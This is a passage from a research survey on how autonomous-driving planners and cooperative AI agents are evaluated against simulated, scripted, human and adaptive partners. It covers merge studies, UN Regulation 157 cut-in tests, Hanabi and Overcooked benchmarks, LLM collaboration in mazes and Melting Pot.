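| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61 → 62 | 62 → 46 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 63 → 69 | 66 → 29 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 50 → 34 | 74 → 42 |
| DTPP (rules and learning) | 65 → 58 | 73 → 24 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 27 → 35 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 40 → 21 | 16 → 27 |

In dense traffic, several planners that did well among IDM cars scored far lower among SMART cars. GC-PGP and PlanCNN fell to zero, so they failed in practically every scene. With only ten scenes per group, one failure can move a score by up to ten points, so small differences mean little. But CaRL's drop from 66 to 29 requires lower scores in at least four scenes.

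CaRL appears to have come to rely on other cars yielding. Hagedorn and colleagues note that it trained among IDM cars, and they interpret its drop as a sign that it is sensitive to its training traffic. Fu and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since agents trained in IDM traffic did much worse among replayed cars. But PlanTF, GC-PGP and PlanCNN, which learned from human recordings, also fell steeply, so a planner can evidently benefit from IDM's yielding in a test without having learned to exploit it.

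Rule-based planners held up better partly because they attempted less. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes at all, as Distelzweig and colleagues point out. Yet on a test made up of lane changes, its score of 46 was among the three highest in dense SMART traffic. Staying in its lane avoids the collisions that reduce a score to zero, and the planner still earns points on the other measures. A tester who looked only at the total score could conclude that PDM-Closed negotiates lane changes well when it never attempts one.

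Hagedorn and colleagues argue that many of the dense lane changes were nearly impossible, and that learned planners failed suddenly because the scenes were too far from their training data. In one example, CaRL changes lanes abruptly inside an intersection, surprises another driver and causes a collision. The manoeuvre was risky, but the other driver was simulated by a model that sometimes reacts too weakly when a car departs from the recording, so the score does not establish whether a human would have braked in time.

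## Human drivers as counterparts

Finding out whether a human would have braked for CaRL's lane change requires a human driver in the other car. Staging near-misses on a real road is dangerous, so researchers mostly use driving simulators. In a *coupled* simulator, two people drive in the same virtual scene and each can respond to the other.

### Two people in one merge

For *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, researchers at Delft University of Technology had nine pairs of people drive 110 merges per pair. The participants saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The cars left a tunnel on separate roads, which joined 50 metres further on, and neither driver had right of way. The researchers asked the drivers to keep their starting speed but avoid a crash. Each crash carried a 20-second time penalty, longer than a whole trial.

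In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had changed speed. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds. Let h be the distance in metres by which the left car would lead at the junction if both cars kept their speed, and v the left car's extra speed in metres per second. The researchers' fitted model gives the probability that the left driver went first as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.32 − 1.15h + 3.41v)).

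At equal speeds, a lead of 2 metres gives the left driver an 88% chance of going first. If the cars would arrive together but the left one is 0.8 m/s faster, the left driver's chance is about 5%. To arrive at the same moment, the faster car has to start further back, so its driver sees the other car ahead and tends to let it go first.

In five of the ten conditions that favoured one side, the same side went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. The Delft researchers therefore urge caution about classing drivers as courteous or rude from recordings, as Wang and colleagues did with their 1,077 merges. Some of the "rude" neighbours may have been too far forward to let anyone in. The same problem can affect tests with simulated drivers. If the starting positions determine who goes first, swapping a courteous driver for an assertive one may change little.

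In most trials without a collision, both drivers acted as soon as they gained control, one speeding up and the other slowing down. While still in the tunnel, they had apparently formed the same idea of who should go first. The model predicts that two drivers at equal speeds need about 1.6 seconds to get off a collision course when neither has a lead, and about 0.6 seconds when the driver who goes first has a 4-metre lead.

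In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) analysed the same trials and found that some pairs of drivers shared the effort of avoiding a crash, while in others one driver did nearly all the adjusting. In one pair, the right driver barely changed speed while the left driver braked or accelerated to avoid a crash. The gap between the cars at the junction could be much the same in either case.

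Sometimes the drivers misread each other. One would speed up, then change their mind and brake just as the other began braking in response to the acceleration. These misunderstandings contributed to the 28 collisions in 990 trials.

Siebinga and colleagues also built a model of these drivers that could serve as a simulated counterpart. Each modelled driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car is heading, and changes the plan when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. Two modelled drivers collided in 29 of 990 simulated trials, close to the human figure. But in a few trials both braked and one came to a complete stop, which the human drivers never did. A planner tested against this model could get into standoffs that people would have avoided.

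The experiment left out steering and traffic rules, and each participant faced the same opponent 110 times, so the pairs may have learned each other's habits. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) used a larger and more realistic data set. It comes from 85 pairs in Israel and New York, who wore virtual-reality headsets, steered their own cars and met at intersections where it was unclear who had priority.

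### What a fixed partner hides

Most simulator studies pair one participant with a vehicle that follows a fixed programme. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* describes one experiment in which people watched videos of merges and chose a reaction, and another in which they drove among vehicles with preset movements. Such designs can measure when and how hard a participant brakes, but not how two drivers divide the effort, how long they take to agree, or how often both change their minds at once.

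*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which fifty New York drivers met three kinds of automated car at a virtual intersection with yield signs. One car never yielded, one always did, and the third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to cross. All three matched the participant's approach speed so that both cars would arrive at about the same time. The table shows how often the human went first, calculated from the study's trial counts.

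| Who had right of way | Car that never yields | Car that always yields | Responsive car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated car | 4% | 72% | 45% |
| The human driver | 5% | 81% | 69% |
| Unclear | 6% | 73% | 60% |

Having right of way raised the human's share by 24 percentage points with the responsive car, 9 points with the car that always yielded, and about 1 point with the car that never yielded. A researcher who used only the car that never yielded could wrongly conclude that drivers ignore right of way, when the car had left them no choice. Some of the 24-point increase may come from the responsive car following the rule too, since it had learned from human drivers.

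Even the car that always yielded went first in 48 of 199 trials, presumably because the human waited as well. This is a mild version of the standoff, and it would not show up in tests with an IDM car, which does not hesitate when the road ahead is clear. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the original report on this experiment, found that people had better experiences with the responsive car than with the two fixed ones.

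### Cars that plan around their effect on people

If drivers respond to a car, its planner can try to use that response. The best-known early attempt is by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They objected that planners usually predicted where other cars would go and then stayed out of the way, which made them defensive and hard for others to read. Their planner chose its actions u_R to maximise

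R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R)), where u_H\*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

x is the current situation, R_R is the car's reward, and R_H is the human's reward, which the researchers estimated from examples of human driving. The second expression is the planner's prediction of how the human will respond. In a merge, a planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them. Sadigh and colleagues' planner could predict that the other driver would brake to avoid a crash, and so merge ahead.

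The car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, straddled two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody programmed these tactics by hand, and the user study suggested that they had the intended effects on people. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that also probed the driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection to test whether it could go through.

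*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a small study of this controller, with eight participants and a top-down view. The study compared average paths largely by eye and systematically analysed only coarse results, such as whether the human yielded.

A more basic limit is that the modelled driver is a frozen counterpart, because R_H depends only on the current situation and on what the two cars do next. The later version learns about the driver during an encounter, but the modelled driver still learns nothing about the car. A real commuter who had met the car before might close the gap before it could move in, and a study of single encounters would not show this.

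Scarì and colleagues came closer to testing repeated encounters. They put ten pairs of drivers in a coupled virtual-reality simulator and had each participant merge 20 times with the other human and 20 times with a retuned version of the 2016 controller. The participants believed they were always driving with each other, but the automated cars had their own colours.

The controller did well by the usual measures. Who went first changed only slightly, and although 11 of the 14 collisions involved the automated car, the difference was not statistically significant. But people spent longer watching the automated car and more often felt unsafe after meeting it. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Of these, five reported taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious.

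Some people changed how they drove once they recognised a particular kind of car, though not all in the same direction. This evidence comes from questionnaires, and the questions about colour may have prompted some of the answers. The study does not trace how behaviour changed from the first encounter to the twentieth. The simulator also had no rear-view mirrors, which matter when merging.

### Do drivers take advantage of automated cars?

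The watchful policy in the merge example loses most of its value if drivers learn that it backs off. This can happen on real roads only if drivers recognise automated cars and treat them differently.

There is some evidence that people drive differently around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. For *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), Trende, Unni and colleagues asked people in a simulator to choose whether to merge in front of human-driven or automated vehicles. Under time pressure, participants accepted significantly more gaps in front of the automated ones. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field experiments with an automated Chevrolet Bolt, in which drivers followed the car at shorter distances and could exploit it by merging abruptly in front, which aggressive drivers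 were more likely to do.

The largest comparison comes from ordinary traffic. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars, all found in Waymo's recordings.

| | In front of Waymo | In front of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
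| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was 2 metres shorter in front of Waymo, and most of this difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to make room, or that they may have learned that it brakes reliably and judge the risk to be lower.

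They count the larger speed difference in front of Waymo as support for exploitation, reasoning that drivers approached at a higher closing speed. But the car cutting in was usually the faster one, and in 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the gap was steady or growing when the driver crossed into the lane. A short gap is less dangerous if the car in front is pulling away, so these cut-ins may have required little response from the Waymo car. The shortest gaps, the most obvious sign of bullying, were also rarer in front of Waymo.

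The recordings are also weak evidence of learning because each lasts about nine seconds, too short to show the same driver meeting a Waymo car for the first time and again a month later. The difference they show between the two kinds of target could come from experience, reputation or how the Waymo car positions itself in traffic. The fall from 90% to 10% in the merge example is still an assumption, and none of these studies measures how quickly a real yielding rate would change.

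Operators have meanwhile changed how their cars drive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian there described a Waymo car that started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), passengers noticed the cars hesitating less, passing obstacles more closely and overtaking sooner. Other reported examples included illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs.

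Ludwick's reason concerns hesitation more than exploitation, and neither report gives figures for how other drivers responded. The change still matters for testing because how people behave around an automated car depends partly on how it drives. Gaps recorded around a passive version of the software may not predict how drivers will behave around an assertive one.

### Scripted targets in regulation

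Regulators have to decide whether a car passes, so they need tests that another laboratory can repeat. UN Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020), which took effect in January 2021, sets rules for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car within its lane on motorways, and the regulation's original version limited them to 60 km/h.

In the cut-in test, another vehicle moves into the lane ahead of the automated car. Testers vary the distance, the relative speed and how sharply the target moves across. The target does not adjust to the car behind it. The automated car must avoid a collision if the slower target holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and

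TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, measured when the target's front wheel is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, and v_rel is the speed difference in metres per second. The first term on the right comes from braking at 6 m/s². Removing the speed difference at that rate uses v_rel²/12 metres of the gap, which the car would cover in v_rel/12 seconds at the original closing speed. The other 0.35 seconds allow for delay.

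If the automated car is the follower in the cut-in from the IDM example, it drives at 15 m/s and the target enters 12 metres ahead at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. This is above the threshold of 5/12 + 0.35, or about 0.77 seconds, so the car must avoid the crash. It would be excused only if the target came in less than about 3.8 metres ahead.

For situations without a specific rule, the regulation's text in the legal database Lexploria requires the system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The regulation's early models of such a driver either reacted to a cut-in or did not, while a later proposal added a model that brakes gently in anticipation, as defensive drivers do. A scripted target can test this anticipation because the car only has to read the target's movement.

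A fixed target is also reasonable here because the whole event may last a second or two, which leaves the other driver little time to help. And the regulator wants to know whether the car can avoid a crash without that help, so a target that swerved back into its own lane would make the test easier.

When a test involves negotiation, these reasons count against using a script. If the automated car itself needs to change lanes, the result depends on whether the driver behind makes room, and a script, like a replayed recording, fixes what that driver does before the test begins.

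Even in lane keeping, a single scripted cut-in does not test how other drivers might adapt to the automated car. According to Lexploria's text, the car must normally keep at least 20.8 metres from the vehicle ahead at 50 km/h. After a cut-in it has to open that gap again, which makes room for another driver to move in. Commuters who share a motorway with the car every morning might discover this, which a scripted target cannot do.

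## Ad hoc teamwork and partners that do not adapt

Teammates gain or lose together, unlike a commuter who closes the gap on an automated car and competes with it for space. Neither teammate has a reason to take advantage of the other, but they can still fail if they have different expectations about who will do what. For example, two people carrying a table through a doorway share a goal but still have to settle who walks backwards.

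*Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with teammates the agent has never met. Peter Stone and three colleagues set it as a challenge for AI in 2010, asking for an agent able "to efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list the problem's assumptions: the agent cannot agree on roles or signals in advance, it does not control its teammates, and all team members share an objective, although some may also have goals of their own.

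The agent can still influence what a teammate does next, because its actions change the history hₜ, but it cannot change the teammate's policy μ. If the teammate learns from one episode to the next, the agent cannot change how the teammate learns either.

To score an agent, testers usually pair it with n teammates that it never met in training and take the average:

S(π) = (1/n) Σ J(π, μᵢ),

where the sum runs over the held-out teammates μ₁ to μₙ. The result depends heavily on who is in this set. Many studies fill it with *fixed* teammates, each of which sticks to one way of doing the task. A fixed teammate may walk around the agent or wait for it to move, but nothing the agent does will make it take up a different plan.

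### What a fixed teammate hides

A *convention* is a way of doing a task that works only if everyone follows it, such as driving on the left. Suppose an agent and its teammate each choose convention A or B in every round, without talking. They earn 1 point each round if both choose A, 2 points if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The teammate starts with A. If it will always choose A, the agent should do the same and earn 1 point per round. If the teammate would switch after a failed round or two, the agent could keep choosing B and earn 2 points in every round after the switch. A test with fixed teammates penalizes this strategy, because the agent earns nothing in each round it chooses B.

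Tests with fixed teammates also cannot show what happens when both sides adapt. Suppose the two conventions are now worth 1 point each and both players make their first choice at random. An agent that switches after every mismatch does well with a fixed teammate because it loses at most the first round. But if the teammate follows the same rule and the pair starts with A and B, they switch to B and A, then back to A and B, and never match.

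The table shows average scores over ten rounds. All players keep their choice once they match.

| Agent | Teammate never switches | Teammate switches after every mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Switches after every mismatch | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Switches after half of mismatches, at random | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The agent in the last row scores 9.0 with either teammate, and with a copy of itself, because every mismatch has an even chance of ending in the next round. A tester with only fixed teammates would pick the agent that always switches, which does worst with teammates that adapt. A similar chase occurred between drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' simulator, when one stopped trying to go first just as the other began to brake.

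### Watching ten games and playing one

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of ad hoc teamwork. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a small supply of hints to tell a teammate which of their cards are a particular colour or number. Five complete stacks score 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays scores 0.

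There are too few hints to identify every card, so good teams give hints extra meanings. Bard and colleagues trained agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and found that separate training runs produced different codes. In one run, a colour hint meant that the teammate could probably discard its fourth card. In another, the choice of colour showed which card to play.

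In the test that Bard and colleagues propose, the tester keeps a pool of teams that the agent has not encountered. Before each trial, the agent observes one of these teams play ten games among its own members. It then replaces one member, in a random position, for a single game. The tester resets the agent after each trial so that it remembers nothing in the next. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per team, with at least 100 different sets of observed games. They also advise using copies of a single agent for the rest of the team, because different partners might coordinate poorly with each other and lower the score.

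The ten games let the agent see what the team does when everyone understands the code, so the test measures how well it can learn a convention by watching. Bard and colleagues mention a possible harder alternative, in which the agent plays ten warm-up games with the team. The agent could then also find out how the team reacts to its own hints, which it cannot learn from watching. Frozen teammates, though, could not learn a better code from the agent even in warm-up games.

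Bard and colleagues tried two learning methods with unfamiliar teammates, but neither used the observed games, so their results show only how compatible separately trained agents were. In two-player games, the agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply with one another, in some cases to almost nothing. When the researchers tried to pair the learned agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program, SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that its rules assumed nobody would make.

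The choice of teammates was a problem even in this small experiment. Rainbow, one of the two methods, learned nearly the same strategy in every training run, so Bard and colleagues included only one Rainbow agent. A pool of ten Rainbow agents would have looked varied, but any other Rainbow agent would probably have scored well in it. To detect this kind of similarity, they recommend publishing a table of how every team in the pool scores with every other.

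### Unit tests for a kitchen

Much of the later work uses Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In the simplest research version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, argued that an average score hides rare failures. They borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small case with a known right answer.

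They first listed situations that an agent might handle badly, such as a partner who has just started learning the game or who has left the keyboard. They turned each into one or two scenes in which a person could easily tell what the agent should do. Then they watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately odd ways, to find cases they had missed. Each scene came in several versions with slightly different starting positions, because irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does.

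Half of the ten kinds of test concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. The other half concern the partner:

| What the partner does | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the item from a counter instead |
| Holds the same item as the agent and is closer to using it | Put its own item down |
| Wants to get past the agent | Move out of the way |
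| Stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

An agent passed a test if it did the right thing within a time limit, and its score was the share of 50 runs that it passed. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since a planner that Knott and colleagues designed by hand scored 86% on the kitchen tests and 95% on the first three partner tests. It also scored 75% on the last two partner tests, which were supposed to require memory, although it had almost none. An agent can evidently pass some of those tests without recognising what kind of partner it has.

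Knott and colleagues compared these scores with the average reward that each agent earned with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. When training games started from positions taken from human play, unit-test scores rose in almost every category, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. When agents trained with a mixture of two kinds of partner, the average reward rose but the unit-test scores hardly changed. This is probably because the 20 partners were a mixture of the same two kinds. Partners held out of training can still behave much like the training partners.

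The tests omit the situations where conventions matter most. Knott and colleagues discarded scenes in which the right action was ambiguous, such as a choice between fetching a dish and fetching an onion, where either could be correct depending on how the partner likes to play. In such scenes the two cooks have to coordinate. The remaining tests suit fixed partners, because an agent should get out of the way of a partner who won't move. But an agent that always steps aside would pass that test, and two such agents could keep stepping aside for each other.

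### Partners that can be led

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, test agents both with partners that stick to one convention and with partners that can follow several. They define conventions by how well policies work together. Two policies π and π′ belong to the same convention if

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε,

so that pairing them costs at most a small amount ε compared with the weaker policy playing with its own copy. They belong to different conventions if

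J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ,

where δ is larger than ε.

Their first set of test partners consists of hard-coded policies that each follow one convention. For the second set, they trained each partner as a *best response* to a group of these policies, meaning that it learned the policy that scores highest with the members of that group. Such a partner can work out which convention the other player is following and follow it too, but probably only if it met that convention in training.

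ConventionPlay trains its agent with both kinds of partner. Because some partners are less capable than others, Sriraman and colleagues divide each score by the best that any agent could achieve with the same partner:

E(π, μ) = J(π, μ) / J\*(μ).

In one of their games, two players earn points by meeting at one of four landmarks, some worth more than others. The table shows E as a percentage, averaged over three training runs.

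| Training method | With hard-coded partners | With adaptive partners | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to fixed partners | 92.6 | 78.5 | 59.1 |
| Fictitious co-play (adds clumsier partners) | 94.4 | 74.2 | 49.5 |
| SyKLRBR (trains agents in levels) | 94.3 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
| ConventionPlay | 96.1 | 88.8 | 65.4 |

With hard-coded partners, the four methods score within four points of each other, and the first method's results varied by more than that between training runs. With adaptive partners, the spread is almost 15 points, and fictitious co-play drops from second place to last. Its agents tend to accept the first landmark that works, even when the partner could have followed them to a better one. In a recorded example, ConventionPlay's agent heads for the most valuable landmark and watches the partner. If the partner does not follow, the agent tries the next best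 landmark, and it gives in if the partner turns out to be fixed.

The last column comes closest to the two-convention game, because both players adapt. Fictitious co-play scores 94.4 with partners that never change but 49.5 with a copy of itself. Endless chasing is probably not the main cause of this gap. When Sriraman and colleagues made all the landmarks equally valuable, every method scored at least 96% with every kind of partner, including a copy of itself, so these agents can agree on a place to meet. They seem to have more trouble agreeing on the best one, although we can't tell from the scores how many pairs met at a poor landmark and how many took too long to decide.

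Hard-coded partners are sometimes more informative. In a simpler matching game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay led by about 12 points with them and by about 10 with adaptive partners. In that game, however, two copies of its agent reached only 60%, the lowest of the four methods, while two copies of SyKLRBR's reached 92%. This may be because two agents that both probe before settling interfere with each other.

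The adaptive partners are still frozen in the sense used earlier. They change convention during an episode but do not learn across episodes, so an agent that has led them to its preferred landmark a hundred times can do so just as easily the next time.

### What an agent learns about its partner

An agent has to work out what kind of partner it has to decide whether to lead or follow. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neural networks can do this from a record of past play. A network doing *in-context reinforcement learning* takes its earlier observations, actions and rewards as input when choosing its next action. Its weights stay the same, so any improvement has to come from the record.

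Jing and colleagues trained two such networks on the histories of other agents learning to play with 80 different teammates in a harder version of Overcooked, where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. They then paired the networks with four families of hand-written teammates for 100 episodes at a time. The teammates never changed, so only the network's own adaptation could raise the score. S(π), averaged over teammates and familiar kitchens, was 8.1 for one network and 7.4 for the other. A random agent also scored 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the networks scored 2.6 and 6.9, respectively, and the random agent scored 8.0.

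Scores stayed flat over the 100 episodes in almost every setting. A flat curve could also come from an agent that adapts fully within the first episode, but that is unlikely for networks that score no better than chance. Larger networks, longer records and information about the teammate's actions made little difference.

The formula also has a weakness, because in four of the six familiar kitchens S(π) measures the teammate far more than the agent. With the most capable family of teammates, which do nearly all the cooking themselves, the random agent scored between 35 and 40 in those kitchens, against 40 for the networks. With the two least capable families, no agent scored above zero. Dividing by the best achievable score, as Sriraman and colleagues do, would show whether a zero was the agent's failure or the most that any agent could get. Subtracting the random agent's score would remove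 the points that the teammate earns alone.

The two wider kitchens were more informative. In one, both networks beat the random agent. In the other, they averaged −7.9 and −15.9, worse than the random agent's 0 and worse than if they had stood still, because the game deducts points for serving the wrong dish.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found much more adaptation. Their agents received no instruction or extra reward for studying the partner, but they had a memory and trained with many different partners. Some partners prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly, and others did the reverse. The agents also had an extra action that set the partner's current task, so they could earn more reward by finding out what each partner did well.

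After training the agents, the researchers used a simple linear classifier to predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory. Its predictions were no better than guessing at the start of an episode, but improved as the two cooks worked together. They were most accurate for agents that had all three advantages. Agents that trained with varied partners but could not assign tasks stored less about their partners than agents that trained with a single partner.

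The title overstates the result, because agents without the extra action still learned something about their partners. In another experiment, the agents could not see their partners, and the partners did only one task, so there was nothing to assign. Agents that trained with partners of varying skill still made 9.4 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents that trained with only one partner.

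The partner in the main experiment also obeyed every command, so it was as accommodating as a car controlled by IDM. The agent had to discover how fast the partner worked, but not whether it would cooperate. A person might finish the current task first or ignore the command.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the tasks. This is a good test of whether an agent notices change. But the swap happens at a set time whatever the agent does, like an event in a scripted driving scenario, so it cannot show whether the agent caused a change in its partner.

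### Do people produce the same ranking?

Two recent studies put the same agents with simulated partners and with people. The first, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), introduces an agent called TALENTS, which sorts partners into K types by style of play. Each type predicts what the partner will do next, and types that predict badly lose weight. After each step, the agent moves all the weights slightly towards equality:

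w ← (1 − α)w + α/K.

With five types and the study's α of 0.4, even a type that has predicted badly for minutes keeps a weight of at least 0.08, so the agent can quickly recognise a change in the partner's style. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without this step kept its old belief and scored lower in the second half.

The researchers compared TALENTS with a best response to a population of agents and with GAMMA, which trains with partners generated by a neural network. The table shows average scores with 12 simulated partners that were new to all three, in the kitchens that the researchers also used with people.

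| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 |
| GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 |
| Best response to the population | 470 | 454 | 79 |

In the human study, 119 participants each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents, all in the same kitchen. Overall, teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either other agent, and participants trusted TALENTS more than the best-response agent.

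TALENTS therefore came first with people overall and with simulated partners in most kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the best-response agent did better with simulated partners. The human results combine all three kitchens, so they do not show which agent people did better with in that one. Scores in Forced Coordination are so low that they hardly affect the total. With simulated partners, the best-response agent leads by 22 points there and trails by 189 and 373 in the other two kitchens. If human scores were on a similar scale, TALENTS would win overall whichever agent people did better with in Forced Coordination.

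The second study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), had 73 participants. Its agent, CECP, trains with a population of partners in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. The participants played a short game with each of six agents, in random order, in two kitchens. CECP had not trained in those kitchens, but most of the other agents had. CECP scored highest with people, with agents trained separately by the same method, and with simulated partners that imitate recorded human play. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

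Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that CECP adapts to its partner's skill. In one scene, the agent holds an onion and can choose between two pots. With a well-trained partner, it uses the nearer pot, since the partner is likely to fill the other. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the pot that needs only one more onion, so that at least one soup gets cooked. Its internal estimate of a human partner's skill loosely matched participants' self-reported experience.

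In each study, the agent that did best with simulated partners also did best with people. This supports the use of simulated partners less than it seems to, because each study compares a new agent with older ones, and the new one wins almost everywhere. An agent that is better at the game would do best with both even if the simulated partners responded nothing like people. Stronger evidence would come from agents whose ranking depends on the partner, as in Forced Coordination, with a separate human result for each kitchen.

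Participants also played only one round with each agent or one short game. People may adjust within a few minutes, but neither study could show whether a person and an agent that cook together every day settle into a routine, or whether the person gradually leaves more of the work to the agent.

### Language models in pairs

Unlike the players in these games, language models can discuss a convention before they use it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well this works with 32 models. They generated six-by-six mazes and gave each of two models a copy with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the full maze. The models had to agree on every move, but could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

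Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the complete map and once with both partial maps. In the second condition, it had the same information that the two partners had between them in the conversation. If a model can combine the partial maps by itself but fails when it has to talk to a copy of itself, the difficulty lies in working together.

Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, including many that solved almost every maze by themselves. *Distilled* models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tended to get worse the most. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, fell much further than GPT-5's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

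A fixed partner would hide failures like one that occurred between two copies of Grok 3. The copies described squares by pairs of numbers, but one gave the row first and the other assumed that the column came first, even though both had the same training. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same squares under either reading, so nothing seemed wrong until the copies disagreed about whether a square was a wall.

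The opening message made a large difference. The first message from OpenAI's o3 defined a coordinate system, gave a guess at the start's location and requested the squares o3 could not see. GPT-4.1-mini's first message explained the symbols but proposed no way to refer to squares. When Davidson and colleagues paired different models, the result depended strongly on which one sent the first message. Having a strong model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

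A scripted partner with a clear opening message would help a weak model in the same way. The model would only have to follow the coordinate system it was given, so it could pass a test that it would fail with a partner as vague as itself.

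## Testing against populations and best responses

An agent's score with a single partner depends heavily on which partner is chosen. Pairing the agent with many unfamiliar counterparts reduces this dependence. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a standard protocol.

Melting Pot is a suite of simple video games for two to sixteen players. Each game is a *substrate*, made up of a map, objects and rules. The agents under test form the *focal population*, and the unfamiliar agents they will meet form the *background population*. A *scenario* puts members of both populations into one substrate. Researchers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents first meet the background population in the test. The agents under test can react to what they see during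 an episode, but they receive no further training.

If m of the N players come from the focal population, the score is

(1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is a player's total reward and the sum covers only the focal players. In *visitor* scenarios, the strangers are in the majority and the agent has to fit in with them. In *resident* scenarios, the focal agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent.

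Testing agents with copies of themselves revealed a weakness that was not apparent from their training scores. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with a method called OPRE averaged 237.9 points with the agents they had trained alongside and between 139 and 178 with unfamiliar agents. When every player was a copy of the same agent, the average was 1.5. Leibo and colleagues explain that some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

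They also suggest recording the background players' rewards to see whether the tested agents do well by making others do worse. In the merge example, this could reveal that an agent exploits drivers who yield, provided that those drivers' reward penalizes hard braking.

### A stag hunt among strangers

One of the games is based on the *stag hunt*, a classic problem about trust. Eight players walk around collecting "stag" and "hare" items. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive rewards that depend on what they have collected. Two stag players get 4 points each. A hare player gets 2 points whatever the other has, and a stag player who meets a hare player gets nothing. A player with a mixture of items plays each option in proportion to the items they hold, so someone with three stags and one hare expects 3.5 points from a pure stag player and 0.5 from a pure hare player.

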